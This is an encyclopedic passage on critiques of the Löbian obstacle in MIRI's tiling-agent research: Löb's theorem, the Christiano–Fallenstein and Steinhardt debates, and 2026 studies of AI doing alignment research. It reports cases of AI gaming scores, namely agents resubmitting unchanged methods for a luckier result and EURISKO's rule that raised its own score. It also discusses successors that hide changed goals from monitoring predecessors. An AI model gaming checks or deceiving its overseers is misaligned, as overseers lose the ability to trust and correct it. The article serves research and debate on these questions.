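# Critiques of the Löbian obstacle's relevance to aligning machine-learning systems

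## The Löbian obstacle and why MIRI studied it

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty in mathematical logic for AI agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent cannot approve, in general terms, a successor that relies on proofs in the same formal theory. A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or turns into by changing its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, co-founded by Yudkowsky, that studies how to keep very capable AI safe.

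Critics have doubted that people can learn much about today's leading AI systems from this theorem about proof-based agents. Those systems, such as neural networks, get their behaviour mainly from training on data, and they do not look for a formal proof before they act. MIRI's researchers knew that their model was unrealistic but thought it worth studying.

### The problem MIRI had in mind

MIRI was concerned about AI that improves itself. Humans might build a generally intelligent system that then creates a far more intelligent one, either by building a new machine or by rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about the changes it made. MIRI's *New report* (2015) likewise treated an agent's ability to reason reliably about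 its future versions as one part of keeping an "intelligence explosion" in line with human interests.

This reasoning is peculiar because the successor is supposed to be smarter than its parent. The parent cannot list every situation its successor will meet and check what the successor would do in each. If the parent could do that, it would already know all the successor's moves, and the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The parent therefore has to trust the successor based on general facts about how it decides. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that existing methods of program verification could show that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general who must run a whole war is a different problem.

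Soares and Fallenstein justified using formal logic by pointing to autopilot software, where engineers who need very high reliability often use formal methods. An AI might do most of its reasoning less formally and still require something like a proof before making a dangerous change to itself. Yudkowsky also argued that even a small independent chance of disaster each time an AI rewrites itself adds up over many rewrites.

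However, a formal system can reason about itself only within limits, and one with too much ability to do so becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, listed the halting problem, Russell's paradox and the theorems of Gödel and Tarski as examples of these limits. According to the forum post *AI reflection problem*, Yudkowsky had already taken up the question before the 2013 paper, in a 2011 Singularity Summit talk that was largely about how an AI could prove things about its own proofs and rewrite itself on that basis.

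Studying the Löbian obstacle did not require believing that the first powerful AI would be a theorem prover. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, published its *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) while assessing MIRI's plans. One participant guessed that the fastest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but added that a designer who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different.

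### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the sentence φ". T can also talk about its own proofs, by coding them as numbers, so it has a sentence □φ that means "there is a proof of φ in T". Löb's theorem states:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then T also proves φ. T can therefore prove the implication only for sentences it already proves, where the implication adds nothing. Yet one would expect a sensible theory to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since that only expresses confidence that its proofs are sound.

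T's language contains a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. If ψ has a proof, then T can also prove that ψ has a proof, and the two together yield a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Joining this to the assumption □φ → φ gives □ψ → φ.
3. But that is just what ψ amounts to, so T proves ψ.
4. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

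Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows directly from Löb's theorem. If φ is the falsehood 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. If T proves that claim, it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this sort therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

Suppose an agent A1 has a goal G and takes an action b only if T ⊢ b → G, meaning that its theory T proves that b leads to G. A1 considers building a successor, A0, with the same goal, rule and theory. (The numbers run downwards for a reason explained below.) Building A0 is an action, so A1 needs a proof in T that building A0 leads to G.

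A1 can read A0's design. It can therefore prove that, for every action b, if A0 takes b then □(b → G), since A0 acts only on proofs. What A1 wants to conclude is that A0's actions really do lead to G. To get there it needs one more step, for every action b that A0 might take:

□(b → G) → (b → G).

This has the form that Löb's theorem covers, with b → G in place of φ, so T proves it only for actions where T already proves b → G. A1 can therefore approve A0's actions one at a time, by proving for itself that each leads to G, but then it has done all of A0's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to exclude.

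Suppose A0 will run a greenhouse, G is that the plants survive the winter, and b is opening the vents in January. If T contains no proof that opening the vents keeps the plants alive, A0 will leave them shut. A1 still cannot prove the step above for the vents, because by Löb's theorem T would then also prove that opening them keeps the plants alive. The underlying problem is that A1 cannot use T to rule out that T is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so A0 would then open the vents or take any other action it considered. Yet A1 would open the vents itself if it were the first to find a proof in T that doing so keeps the plants alive.

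Weaver (2013) makes the point even more plainly in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. A machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence on which the machine may act. The machine learns only that the sentence is provable, and cannot infer from this that it is true. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.

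One possible fix is to let the machine act on "φ is provable" as well as on φ. Weaver, a mathematician who had taken part in a MIRI workshop that December, agreed that this solves the problem with the assistant, but he found a case it does not solve. Suppose the machine may act once it has proved that some property P holds of every number n. It may be able to prove that each case P(n) is provable and still be unable to prove that P holds of every n. Weaver showed that this happens in every consistent theory of the relevant kind. For example, let P(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that each case is provable. Either n codes no such proof, and a finite calculation confirms this, or n does code one, and the theory is inconsistent and so proves everything. If the theory could then prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency,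 which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

To remedy this, Weaver added a notion of "assertible", which roughly means that one has a perfect justification for a sentence. His extended theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it avoids the contradiction because it has no general principle that whatever is assertible is true. A machine that may act on assertible sentences gets much of the trust it was missing. The difficulty therefore depends on the exact rule by which an agent accepts a reason to act. This matters when the agents in question have no such rule written into them.

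### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, and let T1 be T0 together with axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T1 can't prove the same about itself, but it can prove it about T0. So if A1 reasons in T1 and A0 in T0, A1 can supply the missing step and approve A0 without checking each of its actions.

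A0 then faces the same problem as A1, but with a weaker theory. It cannot approve a successor that uses T0, so it has to find a still weaker theory. A designer can delay the point at which the theories become too weak by starting with a stronger one, such as a T2 that can justify trust in T1 or a T3 that can justify trust in T2, though this makes the first agent more complicated. Each generation can still prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky compared this reserve of logical strength to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as cells divide.

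This is an odd result for a theory of self-improvement. A successor might run faster or have better hardware, and so find more proofs in practice, but each rewrite would shrink the range of what it could ever prove. Human engineers do not seem to face this limit when they approve a new design, which suggests that the formalism omits something about how people come to trust reasoning like their own.

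MIRI wanted a "tiling" agent, one that could avoid the decline. The way a tiling agent makes decisions leads it to approve the construction of similar agents with the same goals, generation after generation, like tiles repeating across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a more general definition, in which a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper, though by their own account these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

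### What the model was for

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky (2013) called the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The paper used first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, because logicians had already worked out how theories in that logic can be used to reason about themselves. He wrote that first-order logic is a poor fit to most real environments outside a computer chip.

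Two larger problems, probability and limited computing power, stayed open. A proof remains valid whatever else one learns, so a checker can accept it regardless of who found it or how. But a probability estimate can fall when new evidence comes in, and someone who chooses which evidence to show can push it up. Having one part of an agent suggest actions and another verify them therefore fails for agents that weigh probabilities. An agent with limited computing power cannot find the best of all possible actions, but a rule that accepts anything good enough is too weak. Yudkowsky thought a third option, Jürgen Schmidhuber's rule for when a program should replace itself with another, was underspecified. The paper's first four chapters covered the Löbian obstacle partly to give readers a clear idea of a "problem with tiling" before these harder ones.

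Yudkowsky defended starting there by comparing the problem to chess. With unlimited computing power, a program that plays perfect chess is easy to describe. It follows every possible line of play to its end, marks the final positions as won, drawn or lost, and works backwards to find the best move. No one can run this program, and it is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who could not describe even the unlimited program would be confused about what playing chess involves, and could not hope to design a limited one. Yudkowsky thought stable self-modification might be similar, but conceded that he could not be certain.

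Soares and Fallenstein recounted that in 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, since no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. By 1950 Claude Shannon could describe an idealised solution using trees of moves, which was a great insight compared with Poe's understanding.

The comparison supports the value of idealised models in general better than it supports this one. The rules of chess were settled before anyone wrote a chess program, whereas nobody in 2013 knew what a self-improving AI would look like. A commenter under Yudkowsky's announcement argued that one could as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its scoring of positions according to which games it wins. With so many candidates, work on any single one seemed very unlikely to prove relevant. Yudkowsky replied that research on a hard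 question has to start with an attempt at a formal model, and that a precise list of what the tiling design could not do would itself be useful. He would also have welcomed a paper about a self-copying economy with stable prices. His reply is a fair account of how theoretical work often begins, but it does not show that the Löbian obstacle would also arise in a different model.

Evidence from MIRI's own circle was mixed on whether the obstacle extends beyond formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the charge that it was an artefact of formal logic, and answered that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. Demski and colleagues, however, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he did not go on to show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Both claims can be right, since Löb's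 theorem is only one of several kinds of self-reference paradox. But if Armstrong was right, the obstacle in its original form is specific to agents that reason by proof, and an argument for its wider relevance needs more than the theorem.

Some of the doubts came from people who had helped with the work. Yudkowsky wrote that a MIRI workshop in November 2012, with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano, had substantially refined the research before the paper appeared. Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later led alignment research at OpenAI, became one of the main sceptics about the research's importance for AI safety.

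## Paul Christiano's argument that capable AI would solve the problem itself

Christiano set out his doubts in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital. He had written it by November 2014, when Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, published a reply. Christiano agreed that no agent can formally believe "anything that I believe is true", and that this raises open philosophical questions. But he thought that an AI that reasons about as well as people do would choose a successor the way it makes any other decision under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. He concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they did not, they could safely hand it to that AI.

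In MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein took a different view from Christiano's. They wanted to concentrate on research that nobody could safely delegate to machines, which they thought included reasoning about smarter successors.

### The successor as one more thing to estimate

Christiano imagined an agent A with the same preferences as its designers, represented by a utility function U that gives better outcomes higher numbers. For any quantity, in the world or in mathematics, A's best guess is as good as the designers'. A is deciding whether to build another agent, B.

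1. The expected value of U if A builds B is a quantity like any other.
2. A estimates quantities as well as humans do, so humans cannot predict that A's estimate of this one will be too high or too low.
3. If B also pursues U, A will recognise that B's existence tends to be good, and will give it the right weight in its decision.

In the greenhouse example, A might study its successor's design, watch it run a spare greenhouse for a winter, and conclude that the plants have a 95% chance of surviving in its care. A would not need a proof that the successor's proofs about the vents are sound. Löb's theorem does not rule out such an estimate.

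The argument depends mostly on the assumption that A estimates *any* quantity as well as people do, including the value of a successor smarter than A or its designers. The conclusion is also only that A will do no worse than people would, so if people cannot tell whether a design is safe, A may not be able to either.

Christiano considered the worry that rewriting an AI calls for extremely high confidence. He did not expect the AI doing the rewriting to be reckless, since an agent with accurate beliefs and the right values would balance reliability and speed correctly. He took more seriously the possibility that it would be too careful, and might correctly refuse to make risky changes while less careful competitors moved ahead. Working out the theory in advance could then save the careful side some time. But he argued that an AI with human-level reasoning would also be human-level at engineering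 reliable systems, so the only question was how much time the early work would save, and he guessed that it would not save much.

Another objection was that the first AI's standards of reasoning might be permanent. If its designers left out some valid pattern of reasoning, the AI would regard that pattern as an error and build successors that rejected it too. Christiano replied that an effective reasoner provisionally accepts whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. He thought the history of logic suggested that humans had also argued about their rules and fitted them to the facts. One commenter was not fully convinced, because the usual first-order axioms for the whole numbers also fit other structures, and the commenter could not see how an AI that started from such axioms would single out the ordinary numbers. The commenter's best answer, which was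 close to Christiano's, was that the AI might adopt set theory because it was useful and define the ordinary numbers within it.

### Self-trust from a track record

The agents in the 2013 tiling paper need a general guarantee that whatever their theory proves is true. Christiano pointed out that people have no such guarantee about themselves. They trust their own judgment to the extent that they have seen it turn out right.

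He thought an agent should treat its own judgments much like those of wise peers. A well-informed friend's belief is evidence, perhaps strong evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it. Löb's theorem blocks the much stronger guarantee that the tiling agents need, one that must hold whatever else they learn.

Christiano illustrated the difference with a sentence about an agent's own credence (the probability it assigns to a claim). Let X be "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Suppose an agent learns that it assigns X a probability of 49%. That makes X true, so the agent changes its mind and believes X. Its old credence was reasonable given what it knew before, but the new fact overrides it. The example works if X refers to the credence the agent held before it learned this fact. If X refers to the agent's credence at every moment, believing X makes it false, and the agent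 has to change its mind again.

Christiano acknowledged that he had no full theory of how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or of how the result of reasoning can count as evidence. He accepted that reasoning about oneself might be a productive test case for theories of logical uncertainty, though he did not think this was MIRI's motive. He expected these questions to need different techniques from MIRI's, and saw little promise in methods for "licensing" successors unless those methods improved an agent's predictions.

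### Why only a few rewrites would matter

Yudkowsky had worried that small risks would add up over many rewrites. Christiano thought that only a few of those rewrites mattered. He argued that a bug is not catastrophic before AI does most of the work of designing AI. Once it does, a few changes make the system so much better at design that it supersedes the earlier work. Ten improvements that each raise efficiency by 30% multiply it by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8. He concluded that people should talk about "tens" of changes at most, not "billions".

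A commenter thought that 30% was large even for a major software change in machine learning. With improvements of 3%, reaching the same total would take about 89 steps, still far fewer than billions. An AI could also save up small improvements and install them together. Just before it installed a batch worth 30%, it would still be running at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had.

The arithmetic shows how few large steps separate the first AI from a much more capable one, but not that each step is safe. Christiano's argument for safety relied mainly on supervision. Earlier versions of a system could watch later ones and check that they behaved as intended. When a change brings only a small gain, the old version is nearly as capable as the new one, so it is well placed to listen to the new one's arguments and judge its work.

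The bug Christiano feared most would leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal, so that the program had a reason to hide the change. He thought engineers could avoid such a specific error much more easily than they could avoid bugs in general. He also thought that even a deceptive system would have to calculate when deception would benefit it, and that an overseer could monitor that calculation. Finally, he thought it unlikely that one surprising situation would defeat several different supervisory systems at once. Christiano offered these engineering claims as intuitions.

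### Fallenstein's reply

Christiano's essay and later discussions moved Fallenstein significantly towards the view that the best plan might be to build a first agent that is as good as humans at mathematical philosophy and let it improve itself some tens of times (Fallenstein 2014, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*). The much smarter agent that resulted would then invent a way of making decisions that was reliable enough for an intelligence explosion. Twenty successive improvements of 30% each would make the agent about 190 times better.

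Under this plan an agent keeps running alongside its successor instead of being replaced by it, and monitors the successor's reasoning closely enough to notice a thought such as "let's deceive my predecessor". If it finds one, it can shut the successor down and fix the bug. Fallenstein added that the first agent needs a clean design that its makers understand, a condition Christiano had not mentioned. Without such a design, nobody could be confident that the monitors were looking in the right places.

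Their remaining disagreement was about the first agent. Fallenstein doubted that people could build one in time while also knowing that it pursued the goals they gave it and would reason well about problems unlike any they had tested it on. Formal proof can give that kind of confidence in many areas, though not in mathematical philosophy. Fallenstein had therefore pictured an AI that reasons informally most of the time but uses something like proofs wherever a mistake would be catastrophic. Such an AI might choose a database's algorithms by informal judgment, then use more rigorous methods to make sure the finished program meets its specification.

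According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky worried mainly about the agent's goals. He at first thought a hard enough test of its reasoning would be sufficient. If the agent proved fifty interesting theorems, and top mathematicians who reviewed the proofs over the next month judged them correct and insightful, he expected that an intelligence explosion started by the agent would produce a superintelligence with the same goals as the agent, whether or not people wanted those goals.

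Fallenstein objected that proving theorems does not use every kind of reasoning the agent would need. An agent might learn that the world is not made of the things its goals refer to, and then have to work out what those goals mean. It might also have to stop thinking of itself as separate from the world it acts on. Yudkowsky seemed to change his view significantly when he heard these examples. It is also impossible to run a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many go well.

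Humans cope with strange situations even though evolution did not select them for skill at philosophy, so one might expect any generally intelligent system to cope too. Fallenstein answered that evolution is much better than human engineers at producing robust things, such as trees that survive holes in their trunks. Human reasoning may be robust because evolution produced it, rather than because all intelligent reasoning is robust.

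Christiano replied in the comments that both of Fallenstein's examples are matters of making good predictions about the world, including the AIs one runs. He thought it was not especially likely that a system would predict well in some contexts and badly in others, and that ordinary techniques could prevent this. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the agent's goals were the harder problem, but was less convinced that research on stable self-modification would help with it.

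This exchange weakened the original case for the Löbian obstacle. Both sides' arguments had come to depend on whether people could build a trustworthy first agent, and a theorem about how agents approve their successors does not settle that question. Fallenstein planned to study a wider variety of models of self-improvement, while continuing some work on logical uncertainty that used something like formal proofs.

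### The competence gap and the Milawa theorem prover

Christiano assumes an AI that reasons as well as humans about everything. Some readers expected AI to begin redesigning itself before reaching that level. One commenter described a machine, specialised in mathematics and computer science, that improves itself too quickly for humans to help. It might never solve the tiling problem, or balance risks as its makers would have wished. The commenter called this a "competence gap", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another participant agreed that this was the main issue, and granted that without such a gap there would be no advantage in doing the work early.

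Christiano thought an AI could plausibly have uneven abilities. But he would have been surprised by one that understood why its designs were effective yet could not understand why it was motivated to do the right things, even with people available to explain. He did not think designing a powerful AI with the right goals was far harder than designing a powerful AI, especially for people who had already done it once.

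Fallenstein reported in a comment that Yudkowsky expected people to use low-level self-improvement on the way to human-level AI. Yudkowsky compared this to programmers' use of compilers, which spare them from writing machine code, and to EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that revised its own rules of thumb and helped its creator, Douglas Lenat. Christiano agreed that machines would take over most AI research tasks well before they matched humans overall, though he was sceptical of claims about EURISKO. A commenter on his essay saw EURISKO as a warning, because it had produced a rule that did nothing but raise its own score.

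Fallenstein found Yudkowsky's scenario plausible but was not convinced that it justified MIRI's work. If AI only helps programmers with low-level tasks, the programmers can keep a small part of the system that only humans may change. The Milawa theorem prover shows how this avoids the Löbian obstacle. Milawa starts with a simple verifier, a program that checks proofs. A user can replace it with one that accepts proofs in a more powerful language, after proving that every theorem the new verifier accepts also has a proof that the old one would accept. The user can later replace the second verifier with a third in the same way.

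An agent in the 2013 model would need to show that its successor's theorems are *true*, which Löb's theorem prevents. Milawa's user has to show only that the old verifier could have proved the new verifier's theorems. An outer program that no verifier can change decides when to switch, so the proof does not have to cover that decision. People supply the missing trust when they decide to rely on the first verifier and the outer program. Later verifiers can accept shorter or more convenient proofs, but only of theorems the first verifier could have proved. They therefore gain no logical strength, but they also don't lose it with each generation, as agents in the 2013 model do.

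Fallenstein thought the approach very problematic for an AI that acts in the world, because it treats part of the system as outside the world and ties the AI to one architecture. MIRI had therefore not pursued it. But Fallenstein wrote that MIRI should be exploring such tricks if early, low-level self-improvement was an important reason to study self-reference.

The order in which AI gains its abilities is still in dispute. Salib (2026) argued in *AI Will Not Want To Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would probably fear more capable systems for the same reasons humans do, and would avoid creating them. He allowed that some AIs might be able to improve themselves without recognising the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve themselves safely. On a Lawfare podcast, he said that recursive self-improvement would be less dangerous than the standard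 story suggests if AIs could see its risks before they were able to do it. This is close to Christiano's picture, except that Salib's AI may decline to build a successor at all.

### What AI could do in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough alignment research that studies of them were relevant to the competence gap, although nobody designed those studies to settle this dispute.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried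 over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the ideas covered, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The study did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is good evidence that AI can search for fixes when a test can score them, but weaker evidence that its ideas are better than people's.

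In another experiment, which came closer to an AI working on its successor, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This supports Christiano's view that people can delegate some of the work. But humans had chosen the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit used to judge the result. The experiment did not test whether an AI could find a fault that nobody had thought to measure, or one that its successor was hiding.

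The setup resembled Fallenstein's protected layer in one respect. In the main experiments, the agents could change the training method, but a separate program scored the results and the operating system blocked access to the unseen test. Even so, a monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping chance would give it a higher score.

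Chen and colleagues also warned that alignment might improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. The resulting competence gap would have a more ordinary cause than Löb's theorem.

AI did much worse when no test could settle the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had safety researchers score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

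With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from random guessing. It scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs whose two proposals came from different research prompts. A commenter on a forum copy of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had little chance to think or look things up. The answers counted as correct are the researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

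The two studies are consistent with models doing better at work that a test can score than at work that calls for judgment. That is a problem for Christiano's assumption that the AI estimates every quantity as well as people do, because the value of a smarter successor is among the hardest quantities to test. But neither study compared the same models' judgment of safety research with their judgment of how to build more powerful AI, so neither shows the specific gap that MIRI's side feared.

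### Estimates in place of proofs

Christiano later worked on a formal account of reasoning that falls short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies arguments that treat two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. For example, a whole number x picked at random from 1 to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, until one notices that one of the two numbers is always even, which leaves 2 and 3 as the only pair.

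They proposed a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a claim and a set of such arguments and returns a probability. A proof checker can't confirm a claim without a proof, whereas the estimator always returns a probability and may revise it when given another argument. This may let it escape Löb's theorem, whose derivation combines proofs and relies on each of them staying valid. The derivation does not carry over directly to the estimator, because a later argument can undo the support that an earlier one gave. It does not follow that an estimator could justifiably trust itself or a successor.

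The paper also allows for trust based on a track record. Existing methods for logical uncertainty, including MIRI's logical induction, would learn to trust good heuristic arguments only after those arguments had predicted well. Christiano and colleagues saw themselves in the same position, relying on a kind of reasoning that often works and trying to understand why.

They listed six conditions that a good estimator should meet, including accepting ordinary proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no estimator that met them all. They also expected that even valid arguments would sometimes move an estimate away from the truth, and that someone who searched for misleading arguments would usually find some. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem for agents that weigh probabilities, and it would affect Christiano's plan to have an older system listen to a newer one's arguments.

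## Whether self-modifying AI needs proofs

Yudkowsky wanted something like proof because small risks add up over many self-modifications. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he described the aim as a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent risk of disaster from each one. He wrote in the post itself that he was not looking for a feeling of absolute safety.

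If each rewrite has an independent probability p of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n rewrites is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the total risk is about 0.001% over ten rewrites and 63% over a million, and disaster is practically certain over a billion. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion rewrites, each one could carry a risk of only about one in 100 billion. Engineers who relied on testing alone would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was that low.

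When an agent relies on proofs, most of the risk is common to all its rewrites. If the axioms are true and the proof checker works, the billionth theorem is as safe as the first. If an axiom is false, many proofs may fail together, but the agent takes that risk once rather than with each rewrite. Yudkowsky thought this was feasible because early rewrites would happen inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world. He suggested proof only for certain changes at certain stages, such as changes to code that affects how the agent represents its goals. He also allowed that the eventual method might not use theorems, though he expected it to resemble logic in some ways.

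A proof covers only the statement proved, so it does not help engineers who have specified the wrong property. The argument for requiring proofs is also much weaker if Christiano was right that tens of rewrites would be enough.

### Steinhardt's objections

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, replied in 2013 that MIRI's picture of general AI was mostly reasonable but treated self-modification as too different from everything else. Almost any learning changes the learner, so ordinary algorithms already modify themselves. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its changes safe, or that it could. He expected researchers to solve most of MIRI's problems as a side effect of more fundamental work on AI, though he thought it reasonable for MIRI to follow its own intuitions.

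One reply in the discussion restricted "self-modification" to cases where an agent deliberately edits its own low-level algorithms. Training a neural network does not count, because a fixed rule adjusts the network's weights and the network does not decide whether to approve the change. This definition answers Steinhardt's point about learning, but also means the obstacle applies to fewer systems.

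Steinhardt made further objections in the comments on another forum post, *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. People who verify software also face a discouraging theorem, since no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves in a given way. They often succeed anyway, because they can choose programs that are easy to check. Steinhardt imagined an AI replacing the procedure it uses to select actions. The AI could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the new procedure might cause, even if some of those moves never happen. A computer can check every path through a finite list, and if none leads to disaster, the procedure is safe.

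He also complained that MIRI had given no concrete example of the obstacle causing trouble, while everything he knew from AI and verification work suggested that it would not. Another commenter proposed a test case in which a robot arm bakes cakes inside a box that also contains a red button that kills a puppy when pressed. A safety module vetoes any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the robot rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The module would have little reason to block the replacement of a slow sorting routine with a faster one, since programmers can prove that both give the same output. A rewrite of the safety module itself would be much harder to judge.

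Fallenstein answered that the Löbian obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability, which verifiers avoid by choosing convenient programs. Steinhardt's methods work by reasoning about what a particular program does, but the designers of a self-improving AI have to approve a first agent that builds a second, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. They can't inspect the millionth agent, which may use design principles they don't understand. They can only argue that it will be safe because the agent before it builds only safe successors, and that this agent was safe for the same reason. The first agent is not much smarter than its designers, so it needs the same argument. It has to conclude that the next agent will reason correctly, as A1 had to conclude about A0.

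Fallenstein could not describe a realistic AI that runs into the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe a general AI that works in the real world. There were only toy models and an expectation that a real system would use something very much like formal proof for most changes to itself. This reasonably answers a demand for a working example, but Steinhardt doubted the expectation about formal proof itself.

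### The example of human reasoning

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that evolution produced humans, who do not seem to be hindered by the Löbian obstacle. People adopt new habits of thought and can convince themselves that these are better. AI developers might likewise build machines that never face the obstacle, or they might solve it in the ordinary course of their work.

Christiano, then defending the research, replied that one could have discouraged the first logicians in the same way. Evolution produced people who reason well without a formal system of deduction, yet formalising deduction was worthwhile. He agreed that real agents would probably not use logic so naively, and that probabilities soften the impossibility proofs, but said nobody had shown that a probabilistic agent could reason well about itself. He worried that people might build powerful AI without a good framework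 for understanding it. The commenter answered that the two cases differ. Evolution's success suggests that AI developers will also get past the obstacle, but not that they will do it the way humans do, so it gives no reason to avoid formal methods.

Fallenstein replied that evolution had to make humans able to plan and to predict their own behaviour, but not with the extreme reliability that a long series of rewrites requires. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. It might end up with very different values, or stop working. Or it might think hard about how much confidence each change needs, realise that ordinary human reasoning cannot provide it, and give up on most of the changes. Fallenstein knew of no way to get enough confidence except formally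 verified proofs, but said that a convincing case to the contrary would make the obstacle seem less important in practice.

Fallenstein then guessed that Steinhardt believed there is probably some form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic, that escapes Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for self-modifying AI. Steinhardt said this was essentially right. Fallenstein thought such reasoning might exist, but saw little reason to expect AI researchers to find it automatically.

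Wei Dai, another participant, asked why a first AI without a solution to the obstacle couldn't build a second AI with one, if humans have no built-in solution but can build an AI that does. Fallenstein replied that this plan would save time only if the first AI were much better at AI design than its makers, and expected self-improvement to begin before then. Fallenstein also argued that designers who left the problem unsolved would be unable to use formal logic in any straightforward way for the first AI's reasoning about its successor. This second reason matters only if logic-based designs are promising.

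### Limiting risk without proof

An endless series of rewrites can be fairly safe even if every rewrite carries some risk. Jonah Sinick, the commenter who had compared self-improving AI to the Chinese economy, pointed out that the risks only have to shrink fast enough. If they are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total risk is about 1.1%. The first rewrite accounts for about 90% of that total, so most of the danger comes while the AI is least capable. Another commenter asked why the risks should fall, and doubted that humans or lesser AIs could help the system enough in the time available. Sinick expected AI to become more stable as it developed, as he thought China's economic growth had.

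Steinhardt suggested using martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Fallenstein worked out what this could mean. Let X be a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of an AI, where 0 means permanent failure. Suppose that, given everything known at each step, the expected next score is at least as high as the present one. (Steinhardt noted that the correct name for this is a submartingale.)

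1. The expected score at any later time is at least the starting score, X₀.
2. No score exceeds 1, so the expected score cannot be higher than the probability that the score is above 0.
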